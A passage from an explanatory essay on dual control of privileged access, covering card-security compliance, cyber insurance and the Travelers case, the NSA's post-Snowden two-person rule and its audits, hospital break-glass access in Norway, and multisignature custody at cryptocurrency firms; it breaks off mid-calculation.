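In 2023, 87% of companies fully met the requirement to restrict access to those who need it. Only 57% fully met the requirement on identifying users, which covers unique accounts and multi-factor authentication, and 52% the one on secure software, which covers separating development from the live system. Verizon found in 2013 that 64% of organisations did not limit each account with access to card data to one user. That suggests some progress over the decade, although the measures and the companies were different.

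### Whether compliance prevents breaches

The evidence that the standard prevents breaches is thin. eWeek reported that, in Verizon's 2018 research, only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed theft of card data had met the requirement to track and monitor access at the time. In Verizon's 2023 sample, 60% of companies met that requirement at the interim check. If 60% were the normal rate, these figures would imply that a company that met the requirement was about one-sixteenth as likely to suffer a breach as one that did not.

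Monitoring almost certainly doesn't help that much. The two figures come from different years and different groups of companies. Investigators who arrive after a theft also have good reason to search for faults, and may find some that a routine check would miss. A company that monitors access carefully probably does other things well, such as installing security updates promptly.

Critics object that the merchant chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one, as an external auditor might. Critics also commonly complain that companies prepare for the assessment and then relax, and the results of the interim checks support this complaint.

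The networks reply that an assessment was never meant to guarantee security for a year. Mastercard calls an assessor's attestation a "snapshot" of a service provider's controls, and disclaims liability to anyone who relies on its list of compliant providers. Visa requires merchants to comply at all times. It may waive its penalties after a breach if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was out of compliance before or during the breach.

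This is a fair account of what an assessment can do, but it also makes the standard hard to fault. If only 14% of companies comply fully on an ordinary day, investigators would find 86% of breached companies out of compliance even if compliance had no effect on breaches. A network could then blame most breaches on the merchant without examining whether the standard works.

A better test would follow Iliev's study of Sarbanes-Oxley and compare breaches at similar merchants that had to adopt a control at different times. The networks' tiers and staggered deadlines could make this possible.

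### Cyber insurers and the Travelers case

Insurers ask about a company's security before deciding whether to cover it and at what price. Their application forms commonly include questions about multi-factor authentication, and many also include questions about privileged-access management. In May 2021, a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, shut Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for several days. JD Supra (2022) reported that more insurers began to require multi-factor authentication after the attack.

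The next year, Travelers, a large American insurer, went to court over a false answer. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, had applied for a cyber policy, and its chief executive had signed a form stating that the company used multi-factor authentication. Travelers issued the policy in April 2022. In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware. Travelers then found that ICS used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, not its server or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

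On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. That goes further than refusing one claim, because ICS would lose all its cover under the policy. Reed Smith's *Recent developments in cyber insurance and where uncertainty lurks* (2023) calls the suit the first of its kind over multi-factor authentication. ICS gave in after seven weeks. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two companies agreed the policy was void "from its inception" and covered no past, present or future claims.

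Because ICS agreed, the court never had to decide how much of a network multi-factor authentication must cover before a company can honestly claim to use it. The chief executive may have lied or misunderstood a technical question. Either possibility gives companies applying for insurance good reason to worry, and an executive signing such a form should ask the IT department first.

Travelers could have checked the answer before it sold the policy. In *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?*, the research firm Forrester argues that failing to validate such statements is costly for both sides. But inspections also cost money. If an insurer has 1,000 small customers and each inspection costs $3,000, inspecting all of them every year would cost $3 million a year. If 20 of them make a claim, inspecting only those 20 would cost $60,000.

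The cheaper method protects the insurer's money, but the insurer discovers the missing control only after the attack. A customer who misread the form gets no warning and then has no cover. BancorpSouth had a similar incentive once Choice Escrow had signed the waiver.

### Whether insurers improve security

Insurers record both their customers' answers about security controls and the claims those customers make, so they are well placed to find out which controls work. But their figures can mislead, partly because some answers are wrong. An insurer that believed ICS's answers would have counted it as a company that was attacked despite having multi-factor authentication.

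Suppose 1,000 customers tell an insurer they use a control, and 200 of them are mistaken. If 1% of companies with the control make a claim each year, and 4% of those without it do, the group will make 16 claims, a rate of 1.6%. The insurer would compare that with the 4% rate among customers who say they don't use the control and conclude that it cuts claims by 60%, when the true figure is 75%.

Other biases run in the opposite direction. Companies that adopt multi-factor authentication early tend to be better run, so better management may explain some of the difference in claims. Insurers also have an interest in finding large benefits, which justify their application questions and help sell the security services that some of them offer.

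Even if a control works well, insurers may not be the reason companies adopted it. Many would have introduced multi-factor authentication anyway after seeing what ransomware did to others. To credit insurers, a researcher would have to find companies that changed their security to meet an insurer's demands when applying for or renewing a policy, and compare them with similar companies that faced no such demands.

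Price is a fairly weak incentive, especially when premiums are falling, as they were between 2024 and 2026. If a company pays $50,000 a year and gets 10% off for better controls, it saves $5,000. If the premium drops to $35,000, the same discount saves $3,500, but the controls cost as much as before. Insurers competing for customers may also be tempted to ask fewer questions. They still have a reason to keep the questions that best predict claims, because an insurer that drops them will attract customers other insurers have turned down.

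### Exclusion compared with the price of cover

The card networks have more power over companies than insurers do, because a shop wants to accept every major card but a company needs only one cyber insurer. If Mastercard relaxed its rules, a shop that also took Visa would still have to meet Visa's, so competition does little to weaken the networks' standard. Competition can easily weaken an insurer's standard, because companies with weak controls can move to a less demanding insurer. A company that finds every insurer too demanding can also decide to bear the risk itself.

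Insurers can adapt more easily than card networks. They can charge a company with weak controls a bit more, exclude ransomware from its policy, or change their questions at the next renewal. A card network can fine a merchant, but its strongest penalty is to cut off card payments, which could close the business and would cost the network its fees. Insurers also care about a much wider range of losses. Card networks want to protect card data, so a hotel could satisfy them while leaving its payroll open to theft.

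In both cases the company under pressure pays for the controls. Merchants pay to meet the card standard, but much of the benefit goes to issuers, who have fewer cards to replace. An insured company gets more of the benefit itself, because insurance rarely covers the full cost of an attack.

Card networks and insurers do little to limit the people who run the companies subject to their rules. The rules mainly bind administrators, developers and other staff, and the card standard lets management authorise a documented, temporary bypass of multi-factor authentication. ICS's insurer relied on the signature of the company's chief executive.

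## The two-person rule for system administrators at the NSA after Snowden

In June 2013, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, announced a two-person rule for system administrators, even though card networks and insurers had no power to impose one. Less than two weeks earlier, newspapers had begun publishing documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as an administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Official inquiries estimated that he took about 1.5 million classified documents.

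### Why administrators are hard to control

An administrator can get round maker-checker software by changing his own permissions, and can then delete the log entries that would expose him.

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June 2013 that a system administrator who misuses his authority is "a huge problem", because administrators help run the network and also set up its auditing (*House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*). The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators. Most were contractors, because the agency had outsourced much of its IT work about twelve years earlier to shrink its own workforce.

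The NSA already required a second person's approval to search its database of Americans' phone records. An analyst had to write down a reason for the search, and one of 22 named people had to approve the phone number. A court that oversees surveillance had set that rule to protect the public's privacy, but no court had a similar reason to protect the NSA from its own administrators.

The American military had also used such rules before. According to Bruce Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the Navy put its encryption keys under two-person control after John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, then an Army private, copied hundreds of thousands of secret files onto CDs and gave them to WikiLeaks. Some military units then required a second person to watch anyone who copied files from a secure network, according to a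 Forbes article reposted by the blog briskinfosec (2013). The article's author was surprised that the NSA didn't already do the same.

### What Snowden's job let him do

The fullest official account is a report that the House Intelligence Committee adopted unanimously, according to its announcement, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016). Snowden and other critics reject the report's conclusions, as The Intercept reported in *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee's staff didn't interview Snowden's co-workers, and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Much of the dispute is about Snowden's character and motives. His methods are less disputed, although the committee also relied heavily on the NSA for information about them.

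Snowden's work in Hawaii included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his transfers set off no alarms. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began collecting documents in July 2012 with two downloading programs that the NSA provided for administrators. He also used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details, which gave him access to files he could not open with his own account.

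A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more data than most and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that was plausible for someone in his job. Control staff at Société Générale had accepted Jérôme Kerviel's explanations in much the same way.

Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. The Hawaii site was replacing desktop computers with terminals that had no storage of their own, but he asked for a desktop computer that ran as a terminal, so he could still copy files. When he changed jobs in March 2013, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove twenty minutes to his old office after hours to use the one there.

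The NSA's technology chief, Lonny Anderson, told NPR's *Officials* (2013) that the agency had since put removable storage in areas under two-person control. The committee thought that this measure, along with disabling most of the ports and detecting the downloading programs, would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. That seems right about the copying, but a colleague who only had to approve the transfers between servers would probably have said yes, because making them was Snowden's job.

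### The rule, its cost and the plan to cut administrators

Alexander told Congress that the two-person rule was still "work in progress". By July he said that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that two people had to enter a server room together. He warned that the change would take time because the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix. CIO's *Snowden role provided perfect cover NSA data theft* described a rule requiring two people with similar authority to act together on certain tasks, such as backing up data.

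Locking the server rooms would have done little to stop Snowden, who could work from his desk. Locks can keep a thief from removing a disk, but an administrator can usually reach the same data over the network.

In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier warns that two-person control can double personnel costs. It would do so if every administrator always needed a partner. If each of 1,000 administrators needed a colleague for a tenth of the working week, the rule would add the equivalent of 100 full-time jobs, or $15 million a year at a hypothetical $150,000 per job.

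In August Alexander announced that the NSA was cutting about 90% of its system administrators and automating much of their work, according to *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013), Equipo Nizkor's copy of a Reuters report. The agency said the effort had begun before the leaks and had since sped up.

In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job, and argued that an agency with so many computers would always need thousands of trusted people. He agreed that having fewer such people was the best defence. But automation gives each remaining administrator more power, since one script can change thousands of machines. Automation therefore improves security mainly if someone else reads the script before it runs.

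### What the inspectors found

The two-person rule became part of Secure-the-Net, a programme of 40 measures that the NSA's director wanted finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check, which led to the audit *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important for controlling privileged access.

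| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Set up tiers of administrators' rights | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove rights they did not need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
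| Reduce the number of people who may transfer data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks or other sensitive equipment at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. An unlocked rack weakens the two-person rule at the door, because one person can open the rack while the other is looking elsewhere. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. The auditors didn't choose the four sites at random, so the results may not be typical of the whole agency.

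The NSA had less success in reducing the number of privileged users. Before the leak it didn't know how many it had, and it later told the auditors that it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. In the summer of 2013 it took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back, which was a sensible way to find out who needed it. But the agency reported the result as a reduction, and the number of privileged users kept rising afterwards.

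Something similar happened with the people who could transfer data on removable media. The list had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so the agency guessed how many there had been. In January 2014 it made everyone reapply. Fewer people applied than it had guessed, and it declared the measure complete. If it had guessed 2,000 and 1,200 people applied (both figures are invented), it would have recorded a cut of 800 even if only 1,200 people had been approved before. The number of approved people rose over the next twelve months.

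These findings don't show whether the NSA met its 90% target, because administrators are only some of its privileged users and the declassified audit omits the numbers. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had reduced its number of administrators. Even if it had, more people overall were gaining privileged access.

The auditors blamed poor planning. The deputy information chief told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks, and it didn't assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. In some cases, staff declared a measure complete before they wrote the internal report on it.

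The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but defended its record. It called its progress "a good news story" and said it had acted urgently after a serious breach. It also pointed out that no controls could remove all risk from insiders. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted this but thought the agency could have done more. He also considered some of its promises incomplete. For example, its plan to extend the two-stage login still left out some administrators.

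Two years later, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access at its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The agency again agreed with every recommendation (NSA, 2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness six years after Alexander announced the rule.

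### Who could make the NSA act

The leak alone was enough to prompt the announcement. According to Welna's *NSA implementing fix prevent Snowden security breach*, the White House wanted answers from Anderson within a dozen days. Congress was also holding public hearings. Alexander had to promise something, and a two-person rule is easy to explain and obviously relevant.

Congress then had the most power to make the NSA finish the work. In a secret annex to the intelligence law for 2014, it directed the agency to apply a two-person rule to its Tier 3 administrators, apparently the most powerful, and to some in Tier 2. It also authorised money to detect insider threats across the intelligence agencies, and later told the NSA to plan to complete its network security improvements by the end of 2018. Taxpayers paid for all this. The rule limited administrators, many of whom worked for contractors,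 but not the officials who decided what the NSA collected.

The auditors, by contrast, could only recommend changes, and their 2016 findings stayed secret until 2017. The agency has no customers to lose and no share price to protect. It had urgent intelligence work, and its managers told the auditors that they had to balance security against that work. Under those conditions, the easiest way for an official to report progress was to count completed measures.

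Weak outside pressure is only part of the explanation, though. Supervised banks also gave their back offices too little independence, and most companies in Verizon's 2023 sample had let some card-security controls lapse between assessments. Checking that a control works takes continual effort, and the NSA's leaders had less reason to make that effort as time passed after the leak.

After a smaller leak in 2023, the Pentagon did not announce a general two-person rule for administrators. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had posted classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. The Air Force's inspector general found that night-shift staff in his unit sometimes worked alone for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed. The Pentagon's main measures that summer included closer tracking of top-secret documents, systems to detect electronic devices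 in secure rooms, and a new office for insider threats. These measures fit the case fairly well, because Teixeira could read the documents and carry them out without changing permissions or altering logs.

### Privileged-access management

Companies use privileged-access management software to control their administrators. Suppose Maya needs to repair an insurance company's claims database. A strict version works like this:

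1. The software keeps the database's administrator password in an encrypted vault. Maya doesn't know the password.
2. She requests access to that one database for two hours, and gives the reason and the number of the fault report.
3. Her colleague Daniel checks that the fault exists and approves the request. The software won't let Maya approve it herself.
4. The software logs her in through a separate computer, called a gateway, without showing her the password.
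5. The gateway records her screen and the commands she types, and stores the recording where she can't change it.
6. After two hours the software ends the session and changes the password.

A thief who steals an administrator's ordinary password still needs a second person's approval to reach the database, and a dishonest administrator can no longer erase the record of what she did. Time limits reduce the risk further. If an administrator needs these rights for four hours a week but has them permanently, they are exposed for all 168 hours. Granting them only when she needs them cuts that exposure by about 98%.

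The main weakness is that Daniel approves Maya's reason for connecting, not the work she then does. Once connected, she can fix the fault and also copy 50,000 customers' records. The recording would show the copying, but only if somebody watches it. If 30 administrators each spend four hours a week in recorded sessions, they produce 120 hours of video, which would keep three people busy full time. Companies therefore usually watch a sample or use software to look for suspicious commands.

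### A second engineer for each change

At a large technology firm, a second engineer can often check the change itself. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes multi-party authorisation, in which one engineer proposes a sensitive action on the live system and another has to approve it before it takes effect. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg can also stop a program from running in the company's data centres unless a second engineer has reviewed the code.

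Suppose an engineer wants to delete old test records but types a command that would delete every customer's record. Under privileged-access management, her colleague might see only "database clean-up, one hour" and approve it. If he saw the command, he could notice that it covers the wrong table. Reviewing the command works against both mistakes and sabotage, and engineers may accept it more readily because it can also keep them from causing an outage.

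The book describes how approval can fail. An approver needs enough information to judge the request, and may find it awkward to refuse a senior colleague. Two engineers' computers may also share a weakness, so an attacker who controls both can make the request and approve it, much as the thieves at Bangladesh Bank used two officials' logins. To guard against this, Google requires a further approval from a different kind of device, such as a phone. This account by Google's own engineers is good evidence of how the control works, but weaker evidence of how often it stops harm.

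### Where these systems fail

Independent figures on privileged-access management are scarce, and many of the surveys come from companies that sell it. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey reported in 2024 that 73% of businesses restricted administrators' rights to particular users. That is a much lower standard than privileged-access management, because a firm could meet it with one administrator who has permanent access to everything and whose work nobody records.

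A company that buys the software may also leave some accounts outside it. Old servers have their own administrator accounts, programs use passwords that nobody has changed for years, and most companies keep break-glass access for emergencies. If a company puts 950 of its 1,000 privileged accounts in the vault, an attacker can still try the other 50. The company also has to know that an account exists before it can put it in the vault, and the NSA had lost count of its privileged users.

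Approvers get tired as well. If 30 administrators each make four requests a day and two colleagues share the approvals, each colleague has 60 to read. At two minutes each, that takes two hours a day on top of their own work. They will soon start approving requests from people they trust without reading them, which raises r, the chance that an honest second person doesn't look. Requiring fewer approvals can therefore make the control stronger. A company could allow routine restarts automatically and require a second person only for actions such as copying customer data or changing permissions.

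The vault is also an obvious target, because it holds the passwords to everything else, and somebody has to administer it. A company can require two people for changes to its settings and can keep its logs on machines that its administrators don't control, but it still has to trust someone. In September 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent him repeated login requests until he accepted one. The attacker claimed to have then found an administrator's password for Uber's vault in a script on the company's network.

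## Emergency access in hospitals and IT systems

Privileged-access management makes an administrator wait for a colleague to approve her request, but a hospital can't always wait. If an unconscious patient arrives at night and the doctor can't find out that he takes blood thinners, the delay could kill him. Hospitals therefore use break-glass access, which lets the doctor open the record first and the hospital check afterwards whether she had a good reason. Companies keep emergency administrator accounts for much the same purpose.

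Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that the availability of information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, refuse access when in doubt, but a hospital's records system has to allow it, as Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), explains.

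### What happens when a doctor breaks the glass

Suppose the patient's only records are in the hospital's psychiatric department, and Lena, the emergency doctor, can't normally open them. A break-glass event might go like this:

1. Lena searches for the patient. The software refuses to open his record but offers emergency access, with a warning that it will log the visit and that somebody will review it.
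2. She types a reason: "unconscious, possible overdose, need medication list". Some systems also make her enter her password again.
3. The record opens at once, for a limited time. She may have to repeat the request to see other parts of it.
4. The software writes her name, the time, the documents she opened and her reason to a separate log, and alerts the privacy officer.
5. The next day, a reviewer checks that the patient was in the emergency department and that Lena was on duty. If something doesn't fit, the reviewer asks her about it.

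*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for a health card that patients carry, includes the same core steps of override, stated reason, automatic logging and later review.

The reviewer is a second person but acts only after the record has been opened, when a nosy colleague already knows the patient's diagnosis. Review therefore protects patients mainly by deterring staff, and it deters them only if they expect someone to check.

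Logging can also deter people from reading records they should read. Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 5.1% admitted that they had at least once avoided reading information they ought to have read, because the log would show that they had read it.

### The legal basis

The security rule of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires American hospitals to have an emergency access procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (2009) says the procedure is for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency", and the current text, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, marks it as "Required". The clause doesn't prescribe a break-glass button, a stated reason or a deadline for review. A separate standard in the same section covers recording and examining what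 users do.

Norway has more detailed rules. Its law on health personnel gives staff who treat a patient the right to the information they need, unless the patient objects. It forbids them to read records without a reason related to care or some other legal basis. The Norwegian term for emergency access comes from the legal principle of necessity, under which a normally forbidden act may go unpunished if circumstances required it. Under the health sector's code of conduct, hospitals are to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal procedure. *Fact sheet 14*, which explains the code's rules on access, also requires an "official need" for access in general.

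### How the exception became routine

Norwegian hospitals have two ways to override the normal limits on access to patient records. The ordinary override is for patients who are on another ward, have gone home or haven't yet arrived. The emergency override opens the records of any patient, including psychiatric and addiction records. In both cases, the system prompts staff for a reason.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's records system. It found that staff overrode the access controls too often and too widely for the overrides to count as exceptions. The log was also too big to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave for overrides came from a preset list or were uninformative.

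Røstad later counted the uses at eight hospitals in central Norway over one month, in figures that Hystad reports:

| Type of access | Uses in one month |
|---|---|
| Ordinary override | 54,096 |
| Emergency override | 67 |

Staff used the ordinary override 17% of the times they opened a record. A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that staff used it for about 15% of the documents they opened. The project's researchers interviewed 17 frequent users of the override. About half found it irritating, and the rest said you get used to it.

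If each review takes five minutes, one person could review all 67 emergency uses in less than a day. Reviewing the 54,096 ordinary overrides would take about 4,500 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for 30 people.

Doctors in these hospitals clearly did not use emergency access constantly, but they may have had little need to, because the ordinary override already gave them most of what they wanted. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had opened about half of some 100,000 patients' records this way. The paper describes self-authorisation as an emergency mechanism, but Røstad's counts suggest that most such use in Norway was ordinary work, so these figures are poor evidence about emergencies.

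### What the Norwegian auditors found

Hospitals had told Norway's data protection authority that their logs protected privacy well enough to justify giving staff wide access. The national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested that claim in 2014 at four large hospital trusts. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, says that none of the trusts systematically and proactively checked the logs for snooping.

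| Hospital trust | Log checks | Recorded breaches of the rules on records, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Twice a year for prominent patients, and after complaints | About 6–15 |
| Bergen | Monthly for emergency access, otherwise sporadic | 159 |
| St. Olavs, Trondheim | About ten a year | 5 |
| Northern Norway | 45 in three years | 22 |

Staff in Oslo opened records more than 100 million times a year. Bergen's count of 159 breaches probably reflects how it reported breaches more than how its staff behaved, since three of the trusts, including Bergen, admitted that breaches went unreported.

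The software at all four trusts accepted any word or single character as a reason, so a reviewer might see only the letter "x". Oslo and St. Olavs didn't use the emergency override. In one of Oslo's two records systems, the ordinary override gave almost as much access as an emergency override would have. At the northern trust, one employee's override opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, whether or not they were treating the patient.

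Some staff abuse their access. In the 2008 survey, 17.6% admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason. In a later survey of 264 staff in Oslo, 13.6% did. Both surveys rely on staff admitting what they did, so the true shares are probably higher. Neither shows how often people used an override to snoop, and many already had enough access that they didn't need one. The northern trust dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings over its 22 recorded breaches. The other trusts couldn't tell the auditors what had happened to their offenders.

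The data protection authority had criticised hospitals for the same weaknesses after inspections between 2005 and 2008. The audit office could only recommend improvements, and the health minister promised to pass its demands on to the regional health authorities. Hospitals had a defensible reason to go slowly, because stricter enforcement would have had to limit doctors' and nurses' access without interfering with treatment.

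### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a hospital's staff use an override 200 times a day, and its two reviewers can each examine 20 cases a day. That leaves 160 cases unexamined each day. If the reviewers take cases in order, after ten days they have a backlog of 1,600, which would take 40 days to clear even if no new cases arrived. If they ignore the backlog, 80% of overrides are never examined. In the formula for a second person, r is then at least 80%, and higher if reviewers sometimes believe a false explanation.

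The hospital probably couldn't abolish the override, because its staff would refuse to work under a strict rule that sometimes kept them from treating patients. But a nurse can also use the override to read her neighbour's record. If nobody reviews what she does, the strict rule hardly restrains her, and the hospital is relying on her honesty much as it would if it had given her access to everything.

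Full review would take ten people instead of two. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, concluded that a large hospital couldn't feasibly audit all its overrides, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very big job.

Reviewing a random sample takes the least work. If the two reviewers pick 40 of the day's 200 cases at random, each case has a 20% chance of review. A nurse who snoops once probably won't be caught, but if she does it ten times, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of those cases is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If reviewers recognise snooping in only half the cases they see, her chance of being caught after ten falls to 65%.

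Random sampling at least covers everybody. The Oslo trust's checks on access to prominent patients' records protect a politician but not a nurse's neighbour, and complaints depend on patients suspecting something. At St. Olavs, every case of snooping the trust had uncovered began with a specific suspicion or a patient's tip.

Automated triage is meant to direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be misuse. In a pilot that ended in 2012, the Oslo trust tested eight patterns of suspicious use. Software gave each visit to a record a higher score the more it differed from normal use. Of about 7.3 million visits analysed, 150 received an especially high score, and heads of clinics pursued 29 of those further. Two reviewers who each examined 20 cases a day could review all 150 in four days.

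That makes triage look far better than sampling, but the pilot's figures don't show how much snooping the software missed, or how many of the 29 turned out to be misuse. A system that learns what is normal from past logs may also learn to treat snooping as normal if it is common in them. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework* warns that an inaccurate baseline makes detection worse. Staff may also work out which patterns the software looks for. A sensible hospital would give its reviewers perhaps the 30 highest-scoring cases each day and 10 chosen at random from the rest. If reviewers kept finding snooping in the random cases, the hospital would know that the scores were poor.

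### Reducing the number of exceptions

Hospitals can also change the normal rule so that staff need fewer overrides. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log helped with this, because they described legitimate work that the rule did not cover. Suppose 150 of the 200 daily overrides come from specialists whom another ward has asked for advice. If the software opened the record to the specialist when the ward sent its request, only 50 overrides would remain, and the two reviewers could examine 40 of them.

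Norway has been moving towards a system of this kind, in which a decision about treatment, such as a referral or a planned check-up, gives the people who carry it out access to the patient's records. According to the simulation study, this should reduce the burden of review and save health workers time. But when Sørlandet hospital introduced it in 2012, the software didn't suit the work of some staff, and staff found frequent overrides cumbersome. The hospital gave them wider normal access than it had first intended. That shortens the log of exceptions but doesn't protect patients any better, since staff can now open some records without giving a reason.

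Narrowing access can also interfere with people's work. In the 2008 survey, 26.5% of respondents said a lack of access had kept them from doing parts of their job.

Some recent proposals would limit the emergency override. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) would release only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. Lena might see the patient's medication and allergies but not his therapist's notes. This would reduce the harm from misuse even if nobody reviewed the access, but the software could withhold a record that turns out to matter.

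*A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) records two doctors' names for each emergency grant, sets an expiry time and requires confirmation no later than 24 hours after expiry. But in the published code either doctor can confirm, including the one who asked for access, so a hospital would still need an independent reviewer.

### Emergency administrator accounts

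An administrator's normal way of logging in to a system may depend on a login service, a password vault and a colleague's phone. If the login service fails, nobody can log in to repair it. Companies therefore keep a few emergency accounts that don't depend on these things.

Suppose a company keeps two emergency accounts, in case one fails. Each has a long random password in a sealed envelope, and the envelopes are in safes in different buildings. The head of operations can open one safe and the head of security the other. Nobody uses the accounts for ordinary work. Because an emergency account doesn't belong to a particular person, the log records only that somebody used it, so the company also needs a register of who opened the envelope.

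Any login to either account sets off an alarm on the security team's phones. The team calls the person who opened the safe to ask what happened. Afterwards the company compares the log with the fault report, changes the password and seals a new envelope. This is practical because the accounts may go unused for a year. The eight Norwegian hospitals had about 1,800 ordinary overrides a day, too many for an alarm on each to be useful. The alarm also mustn't rely on the system that has failed.

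*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) objects to emergency accounts with permanent powers because an attacker who gets into one gains those powers. It proposes accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve, with an immediate alert to the security team. This applies dual control to emergency access itself, and it would be safer in most emergencies. If a database fails at midnight, two managers can approve a request from their phones in a few minutes.

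But the approval software can fail as well, perhaps in the same outage. A company that relied on it entirely could then be unable to use its emergency accounts or its ordinary ones. It could instead require several approvals for most of its urgent repairs and keep the sealed accounts for when the approval system is down. It would also have to test the sealed accounts every few months to make sure the passwords still work and somebody answers the alarm.

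## Multisignature and threshold custody at cryptocurrency firms

A hospital can review an emergency override the next day and discipline a nurse who misused it, but a cryptocurrency exchange that finds an unauthorised transfer a day later has usually lost the money. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records who owns which coins, and no bank can reverse an entry in it. The CFTC's *In the Matter of BFXNA Inc. d/b/a Bitfinex* (2016), an order from the US derivatives regulator, describes a wallet's private key as a secret number. A person needs this key to spend the bitcoins in the wallet, and anyone who copies it can spend them too.

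Citibank recovered its mistaken Revlon payments because it knew who had the money and could sue them. When bitcoins are stolen, the ledger identifies the thief only by an address. Crypto also has no equivalent of American deposit insurance, according to Communications of the ACM. Victims sometimes get money back, for instance when another exchange freezes it, but they can't count on that. The owners of an exchange therefore have a direct reason to stop any one employee from holding the whole key, whether or not a regulator requires it.

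### Multisignature and threshold signing

An m-of-n multisignature wallet has n private keys, and a transfer needs signatures from any m of them. Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth each hold one key to an exchange's 2-of-3 wallet. Ines proposes to send 50 bitcoins to a customer and signs. Omar checks the transfer and signs too, and the network accepts it. The network would reject the transfer if only Ines had signed. This is dual control, but the computers that maintain the blockchain enforce it, so an administrator at the exchange can't switch it off.

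Threshold signing gets a similar result from a single key that nobody holds in full. Each person has a share of the key, and their devices use the shares to produce one signature together. In a toy version, the key is 5, hidden as the value of the line 5 + 3x at x = 0. Ines, Omar and Ruth get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two of the three people could work out the key. Ines and Omar would calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

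They can also sign without working out the key. Suppose a signature is the key multiplied by a number that represents the transfer, say 10, so the correct signature is 50. Ines multiplies her share by 10 and gets 80, and Omar gets 110. Combining the results in the same way gives 2 × 80 − 110 = 50, and neither device has calculated the key. In this example, anyone could find the key by dividing 50 by 10, but real schemes use signatures that nobody can undo like this, and arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing. By contrast, with the card standard's split keys and the similar secret sharing that Verdict describes, a device rebuilds the whole key for use, so malware on that device could copy it.

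A multisignature transfer carries several signatures on the blockchain, so outsiders can see how many keys signed. A threshold transfer normally carries one ordinary signature, so outsiders can't tell whether one person approved it or five did. The exchange has to keep its own log of who took part.

Replacing Ruth when she leaves also works differently. With a basic bitcoin multisignature wallet, the exchange creates a new address with new keys and moves the coins there. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, a multisignature wallet is usually a small program, and the key holders can sign an instruction that replaces Ruth's key without changing the address. Both changes leave a public record.

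With threshold signing, the devices switch to a new line with the same starting point, such as 5 + x, and give out new shares of 6, 7 and 8. The address stays the same and nothing appears on the blockchain. Ruth's old share doesn't work with anyone's new one. But any two people who kept their old shares could still sign together, so the exchange has to make sure everyone deletes them.

### What 2-of-3 keys are worth

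Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, and the thefts are independent. To rob a 2-of-3 wallet, the thief needs exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

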